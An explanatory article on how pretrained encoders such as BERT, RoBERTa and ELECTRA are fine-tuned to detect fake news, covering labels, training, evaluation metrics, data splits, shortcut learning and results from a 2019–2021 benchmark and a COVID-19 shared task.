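# Fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA as the standard approach to fake-news detection

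## How a pretrained language model is turned into a fake-news classifier

In computer science, fake-news detection means automatically sorting news texts into true and false ones. Since about 2019, researchers have usually done this by briefly training a general-purpose language model on texts labeled "real" or "fake". These models are encoders, which are transformer neural networks that read a whole text at once and turn it into vectors (lists of numbers). The best known are BERT (Google, 2018), RoBERTa (Facebook, 2019) and ELECTRA (Stanford and Google, 2020).

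An encoder of this kind is first pretrained on billions of words of unlabelled text, from which it learns the regularities of a language. Fine-tuning then slightly changes all its weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to fit labelled examples of one task. Fine-tuning is much shorter and cheaper than pretraining, which is long and expensive. Any research group can download the pretrained weights and fine-tune them itself, which largely explains why the method became the baseline, the reference result that a new method has to beat. It is still the baseline today. *MANTIS* (October 2026), a proposal for making detectors more robust, compares its own system with fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and a later relative, DeBERTa, and describes each as a "standard supervised baseline".

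### The task and its labels

The classifier usually receives the text of an article, sometimes only the headline, and labels it "real" or "fake". *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) describes the models in this line of work as using the article alone, with no fact-checking mechanism or search for supporting evidence. A related task, fact verification, does supply evidence. Its best-known dataset, FEVER, contains 185,445 claims made by altering sentences from Wikipedia, together with the relevant evidence for each.

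One practical reason for leaving evidence out is that news is hardest to check when it is fresh. *Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) points out that the context a fact-checker needs is typically missing at that moment. But a classifier that has only the wording of a report cannot check whether the event it describes, such as a minister's resignation, took place. It has to rely on how false reports tend to read and on whatever general knowledge its weights retain from pretraining.

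Researchers also disagree about what "fake" covers. Zhou and colleagues write "unreliable news" instead of "fake news" because "fake" implies an intention to deceive, which nobody can determine from the text. Verhoeven and colleagues surveyed existing datasets and found that they differ especially on satire and propaganda, which some explicitly include and others explicitly exclude. Two classifiers that are both called fake-news detectors may therefore have learned to detect somewhat different things.

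Labels come at one of three levels. At the claim level, experts check a single statement. This gives the most trustworthy labels, but it is slow and expensive, and it removes the statement from its context. Experts also usually have to leave out opinion and speculation, which nobody can verify but make up a good deal of what people post.

At the article level, experts give one verdict on a whole document, even though it may contain a dozen accurate sentences and one blatant lie. Few organisations do this work. The usual sources are the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and GossipCop, which only check what seems worth checking, so datasets built from their verdicts are not a representative sample of the news.

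Labelling articles by publisher makes large datasets possible. An organisation such as Media Bias/Fact Check rates an outlet for its record of factual reporting, and the makers of the dataset give every article from that outlet the same label without reading it. The NELA collections, which use this method, grew from 136,000 articles in the 2017 version to 1.12 million in the 2019 version. However, some of the individual labels are wrong. Zhou and colleagues cite a *Daily Mail* report from September 2018 that the failed Senate candidate Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen for $95 million. The report was accurate, and more highly rated outlets such as the BBC ran very similar ones the same day, but it is labelled "unreliable" because the *Daily Mail* has a low factual rating.

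Some datasets combine article-level and source-level labels. Their makers check each false article individually and fill the "real" class with articles from a few respected outlets, or do the reverse. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a common strategy. It saves labour, but the two classes then differ in source as well as in truth.

### Tokens, attention and the CLS vector

Before an encoder processes an article, a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses a vocabulary of 30,000 pieces, in which "flightless" becomes "flight" plus "less". The network then looks up a vector for each token and adds a vector for the token's position in the text. A further vector marks which of two text segments the token belongs to, which matters when the input is a pair, such as a headline and a body. In BERT-base, the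 smaller version, each vector has 768 numbers.

At this point the vector for "bank" is the same in a story about rivers as in a story about loans. Self-attention changes that by letting every token's vector draw on all the others. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, describes the operation in terms of queries, keys and values, which are three further vectors that the network computes for each token. To update token $i$, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token $j$, divides by the square root of the key's length $d_k$, and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one. The new vector is the weighted average of the values:

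$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

The division keeps the dot products of long vectors from growing so large that one token gets nearly all the attention weight. BERT-base has twelve layers, each running twelve of these operations in parallel, and 110 million parameters in total. BERT-large has 24 layers and 340 million parameters. In both, each token can draw on the tokens before and after it, while in the GPT models of the same period it could draw only on the text to its left.

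Classification needs one vector for the whole article, so BERT's tokeniser puts an artificial token, CLS (for "classification"), at the front of every input. CLS stands for no word, so its vector can collect information from all the other tokens as it passes through the layers. The classifier uses the final state of this vector as a summary of the text. Devlin and colleagues warn that the CLS vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence until the model has been fine-tuned.

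### Three ways to pretrain an encoder

All three encoders learn language from training tasks that need no human labels, because the correct answers come from the text itself. BERT's main task is masked-word prediction. The training program picks 15 per cent of the tokens at random and has the network predict each one from the words on both sides. In Devlin and colleagues' example, the sentence is "my dog is hairy" and the chosen word is "hairy". Eight times in ten, the program replaces it with a special mask token. One time in ten it substitutes a random word ("my dog is apple"), and one time in ten it leaves the word unchanged. The last two cases are included because the mask token never appears in fine-tuning, and a network trained to make predictions only at mask tokens would be badly prepared for ordinary text.

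BERT is also pretrained on a second task, next-sentence prediction. The network receives two passages and has to predict whether the second followed the first in the original document. In half of the pairs, it did. The text for both tasks came from a collection of books and the English Wikipedia, 3.3 billion words in total. Pretraining BERT-base took four days on 16 of Google's specialised chips.

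In masked-word prediction, the right answer is the word that appeared in the original text, whether or not the sentence is true. A network that does well at this must learn a lot about grammar, style and subject matter, and some facts, but the task does not train it to tell a true sentence from a fluent false one.

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT and the same main exercise. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, set out to replicate BERT, concluded that Google had trained it far too little, and changed the procedure:

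- They drew a new random pattern of masked tokens every time a text came up. BERT's program had prepared ten patterns per text in advance and reused them.
- They dropped next-sentence prediction.
- They updated the weights after every 8,000 sequences, where BERT had used 256.
- They used a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces built from bytes, which can encode any text at all without an "unknown" token.
- They trained on 160 gigabytes of text, ten times as much as BERT had.

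The two papers conflict on next-sentence prediction. Devlin and colleagues found that removing it hurt performance, by 3.5 points on one question-answering task. Liu and colleagues found that removing it did no harm or helped slightly, and suggested that the earlier team may have stopped training on it but kept the paired text format designed for it.

On a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, most of RoBERTa's improvement over BERT came before it was trained on any extra text. BERT-large scored 86.6 per cent, and RoBERTa scored 89.0 when trained only on the books and Wikipedia, though that run processed about three times as many sequences as BERT's. Adding the other 144 gigabytes of text raised the score to 89.3, and training five times longer on everything raised it to 90.2. For fake-news detection, the content of the new text may matter more than its volume. More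 than half of it, 76 gigabytes, consisted of 63 million English news articles that a web crawler had gathered between September 2016 and February 2019. RoBERTa has therefore been trained on a great deal of journalism, some of it from the same years as the datasets on which researchers test it, while BERT was trained only on books and Wikipedia.

ELECTRA replaces the exercise itself. Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *ELECTRA*, objected that masked-word prediction wastes most of its input, because the network learns only from the 15 per cent of tokens that it has to guess. Their alternative, replaced-token detection, uses two networks. A small generator, which is itself a masked-word predictor, fills the blanks in a text with plausible words. The filled-in text then goes to a second network, the discriminator, which has to decide for every token whether it is the original or a replacement.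 If the text read "the senator denied the report" and the generator filled a blank with "rumour", the right answers are "original" for the first four words and "replaced" for the fifth. If the generator happens to hit on the original word, that word counts as original. Training minimises the sum of two losses over the whole body of text:

$$\min_{\theta_G,\,\theta_D} \sum_{x} \mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}}(x, \theta_G) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{Disc}}(x, \theta_D)$$

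The first term is the generator's error in guessing masked words. The second is the discriminator's error, summed over all $n$ tokens of the text rather than only the masked ones. In a text of 512 tokens, BERT makes about 77 predictions and ELECTRA's discriminator makes 512. The factor $\lambda$ balances the two terms. Clark and colleagues chose 50 after trying values from 1 to 100. Without a large factor, the generator's term would dominate, because a choice between two answers typically produces a much smaller loss than a choice among 30,000 words. The design resembles an adversarial network, but the generator learns only to guess the masked words well, not to fool the discriminator. After pretraining, the team discards the generator and keeps the discriminator, which is the model known as ELECTRA.

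Clark and colleagues tested their explanation by building versions halfway between BERT and ELECTRA and scoring them on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. BERT scored 82.2 and ELECTRA 85.0. Computing the discriminator's loss on only the 15 per cent of tokens that had been blanks lowered ELECTRA's score to 82.4, which removed nearly all of its advantage. A version of BERT's exercise that made predictions for all tokens reached 84.3. Most of the gain therefore comes from learning at every position. The benefit is largest for small models. An ELECTRA with 14 million weights, which one graphics processor can train in four days, scored 79.9, against 75.1 for a BERT of the same size.

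In the ELECTRA paper, a "fake" token is a word that a small network put in place of another, and a "real" token is an original word. These labels don't indicate whether a sentence is true. "The senator denied the rumour" may be true even if "denied" is a replacement. Replaced-token detection trains the model to recognise which words fit their context, and only tests on false news can show whether this helps to detect it.

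The encoders DistilBERT and DeBERTa also appear often in the literature. DistilBERT is a smaller, faster model trained to imitate BERT's outputs. DeBERTa, from 2020, uses separate vectors for a word's content and its position when it computes attention.

### Fine-tuning, step by step

The first step is to make every article the same length. BERT and its relatives accept at most 512 tokens, two of which are special markers, so short texts are padded and long ones are cut. Usually the end is removed, so a fabricated quotation in the twentieth paragraph never reaches the classifier. Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2019), in *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?*, compared ways of handling long articles. On a Chinese news collection in which 46 per cent of articles were too long, keeping the first 510 tokens gave an error rate of 2.58 per cent, keeping the last 510 gave 3.17, and keeping the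 first 128 and the last 382 gave 2.43. Cutting each article into pieces and merging their vectors was no better. But those classifiers sorted articles by topic, such as sports or business, which is usually clear from any part of an article. The differences may not be as small in fake-news detection, where a single false claim may appear in only one part.

The second step adds a classification layer. It takes the CLS vector $h$, multiplies it by a matrix $W$, adds a vector $b$, and applies softmax to get one probability per label:

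$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Devlin and colleagues leave out $b$. *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* (2021) describes a common software implementation that adds another small layer before the classification layer. These variations matter little. With two labels and a vector of 768 numbers, the classification layer has 1,538 weights. The other roughly 110 million weights come from pretraining.

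Next comes the loss, the number that training tries to make small. The standard choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. Suppose that for some article the layer produces a score of 1.2 for "fake" and −0.4 for "real". Softmax turns these into a probability of "fake" of

$$\frac{e^{1.2}}{e^{1.2} + e^{-0.4}} = \frac{3.32}{3.32 + 0.67} \approx 0.83$$

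If the classifier gives "fake" a probability of 0.83 and the article's label is "fake", the loss is $-\ln 0.83 \approx 0.19$. If the label is "real", the classifier gave the correct answer a probability of only 0.17, and the loss is $-\ln 0.17 \approx 1.77$.

The last step uses backpropagation to calculate how each weight in the classification layer and the encoder's twelve layers contributed to the loss, then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The correction to the two scores is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the correct answer. In the example, that gap is 0.17 if the label is "fake" and 0.83 if it is "real", so a confident mistake produces a correction about five times as large as a confident correct prediction does.

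The adjustments must be small, so the learning rate, which scales each one, is typically 0.00002 to 0.00005 for BERT. Sun and colleagues found that a rate as low as 0.00002 was necessary to keep the network from overwriting what it had learned in pretraining, known as catastrophic forgetting. At 0.0004, training did not converge. Devlin and colleagues recommend adjusting the weights after every 16 or 32 examples and going through the data two to four times; each full pass is an epoch. With 10,000 articles, groups of 16 and three epochs, this makes 1,875 adjustments, compared with a million in pretraining. Other studies use similar but not identical values. For RoBERTa on headlines plus articles, Zhou and colleagues used groups of 8, a rate of 0.00002 and ten epochs, and reported that the results were not sensitive to such settings. *Investigating Text Shortening Strategy in BERT* (2024),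 a study with an Indonesian DistilBERT, used groups of 16, the same rate and five epochs. ELECTRA can be fine-tuned at higher rates, 0.0001 for the base model.

Fine-tuning takes little compute. Devlin and colleagues say every fine-tuning result in their paper can be reproduced within an hour on one of Google's chips or a few hours on an ordinary graphics processor. BERT-large was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they fine-tuned it several times from different random starting points and kept the best run. Clark and colleagues report the median of ten runs for the same reason. Some fake-news datasets contain only a few hundred articles, and on those, a difference of a point or two between methods in a single run is weak evidence that one is better.

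Researchers sometimes freeze the encoder instead of fine-tuning it. They compute its vectors once and train only a small classifier on them. At finding names in text, Devlin and colleagues scored only 0.3 points lower this way than with fine-tuning. A result reported for "BERT" may come from either a frozen or a fine-tuned encoder, and these are different classifiers.

### The linear baseline

An accuracy of 90 per cent means little without the score of a much simpler method on the same data. The usual baseline is logistic regression on word counts. It represents an article as a list of numbers, one for each vocabulary word, giving how often the word occurs in the article, scaled down if the word is common across the whole collection (TF-IDF). This list ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" are represented identically. Training gives each word a single weight, positive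 if the word points to "fake" and negative if it points to "real". The classifier adds up the weighted counts and converts the sum into a probability that the article is fake.

Such a model cannot follow an argument or detect a contradiction, so when it does nearly as well as a transformer, the labels must be largely predictable from vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues recommend it as a probe for this reason. On r/Fakeddit, a dataset of about a million Reddit posts, they found that logistic regression on the words alone scored 86.91 per cent, compared with 86.44 for the published BERT-based result. Researchers can also inspect which words a linear model relies on. Among its strongest features in r/Fakeddit were "psbattle", "colorized" and "clicks", which have more to do with the habits of particular Reddit communities than with lying.

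### Measures of success

Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, works well enough when the two classes are the same size but can mislead when they are not. For example, if 100 of 1,000 articles are fake and a classifier flags 120, 80 of them correctly, it misses 20 fakes and raises 40 false alarms, for an accuracy of 94 per cent. A program that labels every article real would reach 90 per cent without detecting any fakes.

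Precision is the share of flagged articles that are fake, here 80 out of 120, or 0.67. Recall is the share of fakes that the classifier flags, 80 out of 100, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.67 \times 0.80}{0.67 + 0.80} \approx 0.73$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a classifier that flags everything or almost nothing cannot get a high F1. Many papers report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the fake and real classes. In this example the real class has an F1 of 0.97 and the macro-F1 is 0.85, which is twelve points higher than the F1 for the fake class, so a reader who confuses the two figures could misjudge how well the classifier detects fake news.

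These measures all depend on a threshold, usually a probability of 0.5, above which the classifier labels an article fake. Average precision and ROC-AUC need no threshold and depend only on how the classifier ranks the articles from most to least suspicious. Average precision is the mean of the precision values calculated at each fake article in the ranking. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake ranks above a randomly chosen real article, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If four articles are ranked fake, real, fake, real, the precision is 1 at the first fake and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is 0.83. Three of the four possible fake–real pairs are in the right order, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75.

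Precision and average precision depend heavily on how rare fakes are, but ROC-AUC does not. Suppose the classifier above keeps its recall of 80 per cent and its false-alarm rate of 40 in 900 on a news feed where one article in a hundred is fake. Out of 10,000 articles, it would catch 80 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag 440 real ones, so its precision would fall from 0.67 to 0.15. Testing on a dataset with equal numbers of real and fake articles would not reveal this problem.

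### How the data are divided

A classifier's score on the articles it was trained on doesn't show how well it will classify new ones, so researchers set some articles aside for testing. They usually set aside others for choosing settings such as the learning rate. The meaning of the final score depends on how they divide the articles.

The simplest way to divide the articles into training and test data is a random split that holds out, say, a fifth of them. The two sets then share publishers, topics and dates. This is a serious weakness with publisher-level labels, because every article from an outlet has the same label, and a classifier that recognises the outlet from its house style can predict the label from that alone. A publisher-disjoint split prevents this by putting all of an outlet's articles in either the training set or the test set. Its results depend a good deal on which outlets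 are in the test set, so Zhou and colleagues repeated theirs five times and reported the average and the spread.

Splitting by date means training on older articles and testing on newer ones, as a working detector would have to do. It also addresses another possible leak between training and test data. Several outlets often cover the same story within a day or two, so a random split can put one version in the training data and a near-copy in the test data. Zhou and colleagues found no evidence that their models benefited from this, but still advise splitting by date as well as by outlet.

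Each of these divisions creates a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets later. Verhoeven and colleagues list six kinds that a detector should handle: new time periods, new events, new topics, new publishers, a different political leaning, and a different type of misinformation. A cross-dataset test, which trains a model on one dataset and tests it on another gathered by different people, tends to change several of these at once, and often the definition of "fake" too. The test is harsh, and a low score can be hard to interpret. But testing within one dataset is known to give overly optimistic results. Verhoeven and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kochkina and colleagues in which such scores greatly overstated performance on other datasets and other periods.

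### Why a classifier may learn the wrong thing

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in a dataset but has no bearing on whether the text is true. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding such cues in text classifiers, puts the first half of this formally. An attribute $A$ with value $a$ is correlated with a label $y$ in the training data if knowing the attribute changes the odds of the label:

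$$P(Y = y \mid A = a) \neq P(Y = y)$$

If half of all articles in a dataset are fake, but nine in ten of those that mention a certain actress are fake, then her name meets the condition. So would a feature that really did reveal a fabrication. The formula doesn't distinguish between the two, so people have to judge from outside the data whether a feature meets the second half of the definition, "no bearing on the truth".

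The training procedure has no access to that judgement. Fine-tuning looks for the weights $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss over the $N$ training examples:

$$\min_\theta \; -\frac{\ln p_\theta(y_1 \mid x_1) + \dots + \ln p_\theta(y_N \mid x_N)}{N}$$

Here $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the label $y_i$ of article $x_i$. Truth enters this expression only through the labels. Suppose every fake article in a training set contains an internal contradiction and also ends with an appeal for donations. A classifier that detects the contradictions and one that detects the appeals would then assign the same probability to each article's label. Their losses would be equal, and nothing in the formula would favour the first. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes minimising training error as "recklessly absorbing all the correlations found in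 training data", and gives the example of a network that learned to tell cows from camels by whether the background was green or beige.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) shows that a model can rely on a shortcut even when a more reliable feature is available. In an artificial problem, one feature predicted the label perfectly, while the shortcut predicted it only 90 per cent of the time but had larger numerical values. Standard training still produced a model that relied on the shortcut and memorised the remaining tenth of the training examples. The paper traces this to the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as a classifier's scores move further from the boundary between the classes. Training therefore drifts towards whatever separates the examples by the widest margin, and a feature with larger values does that more easily. The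 proof concerns linear models, and an encoder is not linear, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a model will find the right feature whenever it is present.

Real text has many easily learned features that can help a classifier guess the label. In natural language inference, a classifier must decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or neither. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that a small ELECTRA scored 89.4 per cent on this task. The same architecture scored 61.6 per cent when trained on the hypothesis alone, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing, because the wording of the hypotheses often gave away the answer. Text-only fake-news detection is rather similar, since the input never includes the facts that would settle whether a story is true.

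Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, tested directly whether misinformation detectors learn to use such cues. They arranged the training data so that, for instance, false items mostly had a negative tone and true ones a positive tone, then reversed the pairing in the test data. For comparison, they trained the same detector on a random sample of the same size. On Pheme, a collection of rumours from Twitter, a DeBERTa-based detector scored 89.7 per cent after training on the random sample and 31.0 per cent after training on the arranged one. A detector that had learned nothing would score about 50 per cent, so this one was relying on tone and getting answers wrong as a result. The effect varied widely, and on one of the 16 datasets the detector scored 100 per cent both times. Wan and colleagues used a frozen encoder with a small classifier on top, and they created the link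 between tone and truth themselves; in the original Pheme data, true and false items differ little in tone. The experiment therefore shows that a detector will use a cue of this kind when the training data contain one. It does not show how often ordinary fake-news datasets contain such cues, which has to be checked for each dataset.

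## The comparisons of 2019 to 2021 that made fine-tuned transformers the standard baseline

Before 2019, most fake-news detectors used features that researchers had designed by hand. A program counted words per article, letters per word, exclamation marks or parts of speech, and a simple classifier learned how to weigh the counts. Some teams added a score for how positive or negative the wording was. Others parsed each sentence and used its grammatical structure, on the theory that people build sentences differently when they are lying. Khan, Khondaker and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection*, describe a dispute over these grammatical features. One group argued that counts of words and short phrases were not enough and recommended grammatical features, which had identified deceptive writing with 85 to 91 per cent accuracy in earlier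 work. Another researcher then found that they added little to a classifier that already had TF-IDF scores for pairs of words.

From about 2017, neural networks began to replace the hand-made features. A convolutional network slides small filters along the text, each of which responds to certain short runs of words, and keeps the strongest responses. A recurrent network, usually an LSTM (long short-term memory), reads one word at a time and updates a running summary. A Bi-LSTM does this in both directions. Only the first layer of these networks, a table with one fixed vector per word, was learned from other text. They had to learn everything else, including how words combine into sentences, from the labelled articles. An encoder such as BERT has already learned most of this in pretraining.

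The first fake-news studies with BERT appeared in 2019. In one, Jwa and colleagues used BERT to compare an article's headline with its body and reported an F1 score 0.14 higher than the previous best. It was less clear how the new models compared with the full range of older ones on the same data.

### Nineteen methods on three datasets

Khan and colleagues posted the first version of their comparison of fake-news detection methods in May 2019. It covered older classifiers and neural networks but not BERT, and they recommended Naive Bayes for small datasets. Naive Bayes is a simple method that estimates how much more often each word or phrase occurs in fake articles than in real ones, then combines the estimates as if words occurred independently. In the second version, dated 26 March 2021, they added BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, ELECTRA and a slightly older pretrained model, ELMo, and recommended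 a pretrained model for small datasets instead.

Khan and colleagues used three datasets. LIAR contains 12,791 short political statements from PolitiFact, 18 words long on average. They merged its six truth ratings into two. Fake or Real News has 6,335 full articles. The fake ones come from a collection about the 2016 US election, and the real ones from newspapers and broadcasters such as the *New York Times* and NPR. Khan and colleagues compiled the third dataset, the combined corpus, themselves. It has 79,548 articles, mostly from 2015 to 2017, on subjects from politics to health and sport.

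The fake half of the combined corpus came from seven outlets: The Onion, the Borowitz Report and ClickHole, which publish satire, and American News, DC Gazette, Natural News and Activist Report. The real half came from outlets including Reuters, CNN, Fox News and Breitbart. Articles were labelled by publisher, and no outlet is listed on both sides. Khan and colleagues held out a fifth of the articles for testing and balanced the training and test sets by topic, but they did not separate the sets by publisher. A model could therefore label The Onion's test articles correctly just by recognising its house style.

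They fine-tuned the pretrained models for up to ten epochs with a learning rate of 0.00004 and cut every text at 300 tokens, less than half the length of the average article in the combined corpus. The main methods had the following accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | LIAR | Fake or Real News | Combined corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, hand-made features | 56 | 67 | 76 |
| Naive Bayes, word pairs | 60 | 86 | 93 |
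| Convolutional network | 58 | 86 | 93 |
| Bi-LSTM | 58 | 85 | 95 |
| ELMo | 61 | 93 | 91 |
| DistilBERT | 60 | 95 | 93 |
| ELECTRA | 61 | 96 | 95 |
| BERT | 62 | 96 | 95 |
| RoBERTa | 62 | 98 | 96 |

On full articles, the hand-made features did far worse than anything else, and adding sentiment scores to them made almost no difference. How far the encoders beat word counts depends on the dataset. On Fake or Real News, RoBERTa cut the error rate from 14 per cent to 2 per cent. On the combined corpus, RoBERTa beat Naive Bayes by three points, or about 480 of the roughly 15,900 test articles. That gap is too large to put down to chance, but Naive Bayes still equalled DistilBERT and beat ELMo. The 2019 version of the study reported 95 per cent for Naive Bayes on single words. The 2021 version reports 91 per cent for the same setting and 95 per cent for BERT.

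No method did well on LIAR. The best encoders reached 62 per cent accuracy, while always answering "true" would score 56 per cent. The study lists 75 per cent in its summary table for a hierarchical attention network, which builds a vector for each sentence and then one for the article, and describes this network as the best model for LIAR. This is almost certainly an error, because the detailed results show an accuracy of 57 per cent for the same network, with precision and recall consistent with that figure.

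Khan and colleagues cleaned the texts by removing very common words such as "the", correcting the spelling and cutting the endings off words. If the encoders received the texts in this form, as the description implies, RoBERTa reached 96 per cent without most of the grammar it had learned to use in pretraining. That would suggest that the model relied mainly on the choice of words.

The most influential result concerned small training sets. On Fake or Real News, RoBERTa passed 90 per cent accuracy after fine-tuning on only 500 articles, while Naive Bayes scored 65 and the Bi-LSTM stayed below 80. With 300 articles, RoBERTa still reached 84 per cent, but below that its accuracy fell quickly. Khan and colleagues concluded that pretrained models were the best option for languages with few labelled articles, and noted that Dutch, Italian, Arabic and Bangla already had their own BERT models. But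 in this dataset, too, the fake and real articles came from different sources, so the experiment shows that RoBERTa needs few examples to tell the two collections apart, but not whether it relies on anything related to truth.

### The COVID-19 contest of 2021

A public contest had already supported much the same conclusion before the second version of the benchmark appeared. The Constraint workshop, part of the AI conference AAAI 2021, ran a shared task on false news about COVID-19, in which the organisers released labelled training data and teams competed to predict the labels of a test set.

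Patwa, Sharma and colleagues (2020) describe the dataset in *Fighting an Infodemic*. It has 10,700 English posts, 5,600 real and 5,100 fake. The real posts are tweets from 14 official or verified accounts, such as those of the World Health Organization and the Indian Council of Medical Research. An annotator read each tweet and kept it if it contained useful information. The fake posts came from fact-checking sites and social media, and the team checked them by hand.

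The real and fake posts differ in who wrote them as well as in truth. Real posts average 32 words and fake ones 22. Among the most frequent words in the real posts are "cases", "tests", "total" and "confirmed", which are typical of a health ministry's daily bulletin, while the fake posts more often contain "trump", "says" and "video". Some posts labelled fake are not false. One begins "Scene from TV series viral as dead doctors in Italy", which is a fact-checker's description of a hoax.

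The organisers' baseline was a linear support vector machine (SVM). Like logistic regression, it gives each word a weight, but the weights are chosen to leave the widest gap between the classes. It took about a minute to train on TF-IDF scores on an ordinary processor and reached an F1 of 93.3 per cent. This F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size, and is almost identical to accuracy because the classes are nearly equal in size.

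*Overview of CONSTRAINT 2021 Shared Tasks* (Patwa, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2021) reports that 52 of the 166 teams failed to beat the SVM baseline. Gupta, Sukumaran and colleagues (2021), in *Hostility Detection and Covid-19 Fake News Detection in Social Media*, for example, combined word vectors with information about the people and places named in a tweet and scored 93 per cent, about the same as the SVM. The most successful systems used BERT or a related model. The winners scored 98.69 per cent by combining three copies of CT-BERT (COVID-Twitter-BERT), a version of BERT further pretrained on tweets about the pandemic. Raha, Indurthi and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying COVID-19 Fake News in Social Media*, came second with 98.64 per cent.

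The test set had 2,140 posts, and first and second place were one post apart. Each team could submit five sets of predictions and only the best one counted, which makes small differences even less meaningful. The gap between the SVM baseline and the winners is more meaningful, because the SVM got 143 posts wrong and the winners only 28.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested several encoders on the same data in *Transformer-based Language Model Fine-tuning Methods for COVID-19 Fake News Detection*. The figures below are error rates, converted from accuracies, for their models and those of the organisers and the winners.

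| System | Accuracy (%) | Errors in 2,140 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM (organisers) | 93.3 | 143 |
| BERT-base | 97.9 | 46 |
| BERT-large | 98.0 | 42 |
| RoBERTa-base | 98.4 | 35 |
| CT-BERT | 98.4 | 34 |
| RoBERTa-large | 98.6 | 30 |
| Three CT-BERTs (winners) | 98.7 | 28 |
| CT-BERT and RoBERTa combined | 99.0 | 21 |

Most of the improvement comes from replacing the SVM with any pretrained encoder. The ranking of the encoders is much less certain. Bang, Ishii and colleagues (2021), in *Model Generalization on COVID-19 Fake News Detection*, fine-tuned several of the same models for the contest. Their BERT-large scored 97.2 per cent, slightly worse than BERT-base at 98.0, and their RoBERTa-large scored 98.1, only three posts better than BERT-base.

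### What more pretraining on pandemic tweets adds

BERT's vocabulary, fixed in 2018, has no entry for "covid-19", and the model has not learned what the pieces of the word mean together. Fine-tuning on 6,420 labelled posts can partly correct this, but further pretraining can correct more because it needs no labels. Developers of models like CT-BERT continue the masked-word training on a large number of tweets about the pandemic. The model therefore learns how "lockdown", "PPE" and the hashtags of 2020 are used across thousands of contexts, along with the clipped style of tweets, before it is fine-tuned to detect fake news.

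In Chen and colleagues' experiments, CT-BERT made 34 errors and BERT-large 42, a small improvement. Longer general pretraining on more data helped at least as much, since RoBERTa-large made 30 errors without any extra pretraining on COVID-19 text. *A Large Language Model (LLM) Approach to COVID-19 Fake News Detection* (Arif, Fodeh-Jarad and colleagues, 2026) cites another study of the same data, by Wani and colleagues, in which both BERT and DistilBERT did better after extra pretraining on COVID-19 tweets than after fine-tuning alone. The BERT with this extra pretraining also beat CT-BERT.

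Chen and colleagues reached 99.0 per cent by refining CT-BERT and combining it with RoBERTa. They added six whole words to the tokeniser, including "covid-19", "coronavirus" and "lockdown", which corrected one misclassified post. Adversarial training corrected five. It shifts the word vectors slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, then trains the network to classify the altered text correctly. Rescaling the scores before the softmax, so that hard examples counted for more early in training, corrected six. Together, the three changes reduced the errors from 34 to 26, and combining the result with a RoBERTa modified in the same way reduced them to 21.

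Chen and colleagues report the best result for each model rather than an average over several runs. They also took posts that the model had misclassified, including some from the validation set (the data meant for choosing settings), changed a word or two, and added them to the training data. The final model was therefore trained on more labelled data than the plain encoders it is compared with.

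### The same classifiers on other tweets

Bang and colleagues also tested their models on a second, smaller collection of tweets about COVID-19, which other researchers had gathered and labelled. Although the topic, platform and language were the same, RoBERTa-large's score fell from 98.1 per cent to 33.7, and BERT-base's fell to 22.9. Alternative loss functions for noisy labels helped a little, but no model fine-tuned on the full training set scored above 38.2.

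RoBERTa flagged 99 per cent of the false tweets in the new collection, but also about four in five of the true ones. Only 28 of the 200 test tweets were false, so a program that called everything real would have been right 86 per cent of the time. One likely explanation is that RoBERTa had learned to recognise official announcements and call everything else fake, because the real posts in the contest data all came from official and verified accounts. This would work very well in the contest but would wrongly flag true tweets by ordinary users. Bang and colleagues did not test this explanation. Some of the drop may also come from a difference in labelling, since the makers of the new collection asked annotators to what extent a tweet appeared to contain false information.

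They found that a classifier needed very little training data to do well on the contest. After fine-tuning on 64 randomly chosen posts, one per cent of the training data, RoBERTa-large averaged 89 per cent on the contest's test set. They then selected the 64 posts that helped most on validation data from both collections. Training on those raised the score on the second collection to 54.3 per cent but lowered the score on the contest's own test by ten points. Training on more of the contest's data had improved the classifier's results on the contest but made it worse at judging other tweets.

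### FakeBERT and other variants

Once BERT was the obvious starting point, many researchers published systems that added components to it. Contestants in the Constraint task added rules about usernames and web addresses, added measures of how credible a linked site was, or combined the votes of several encoders. FakeBERT, which Kaliyar, Goswami and Narang published in 2021, is a typical and widely used example. It passes BERT's token vectors through convolution and pooling layers, like those in earlier detectors, and then through fully connected layers that produce the classification.

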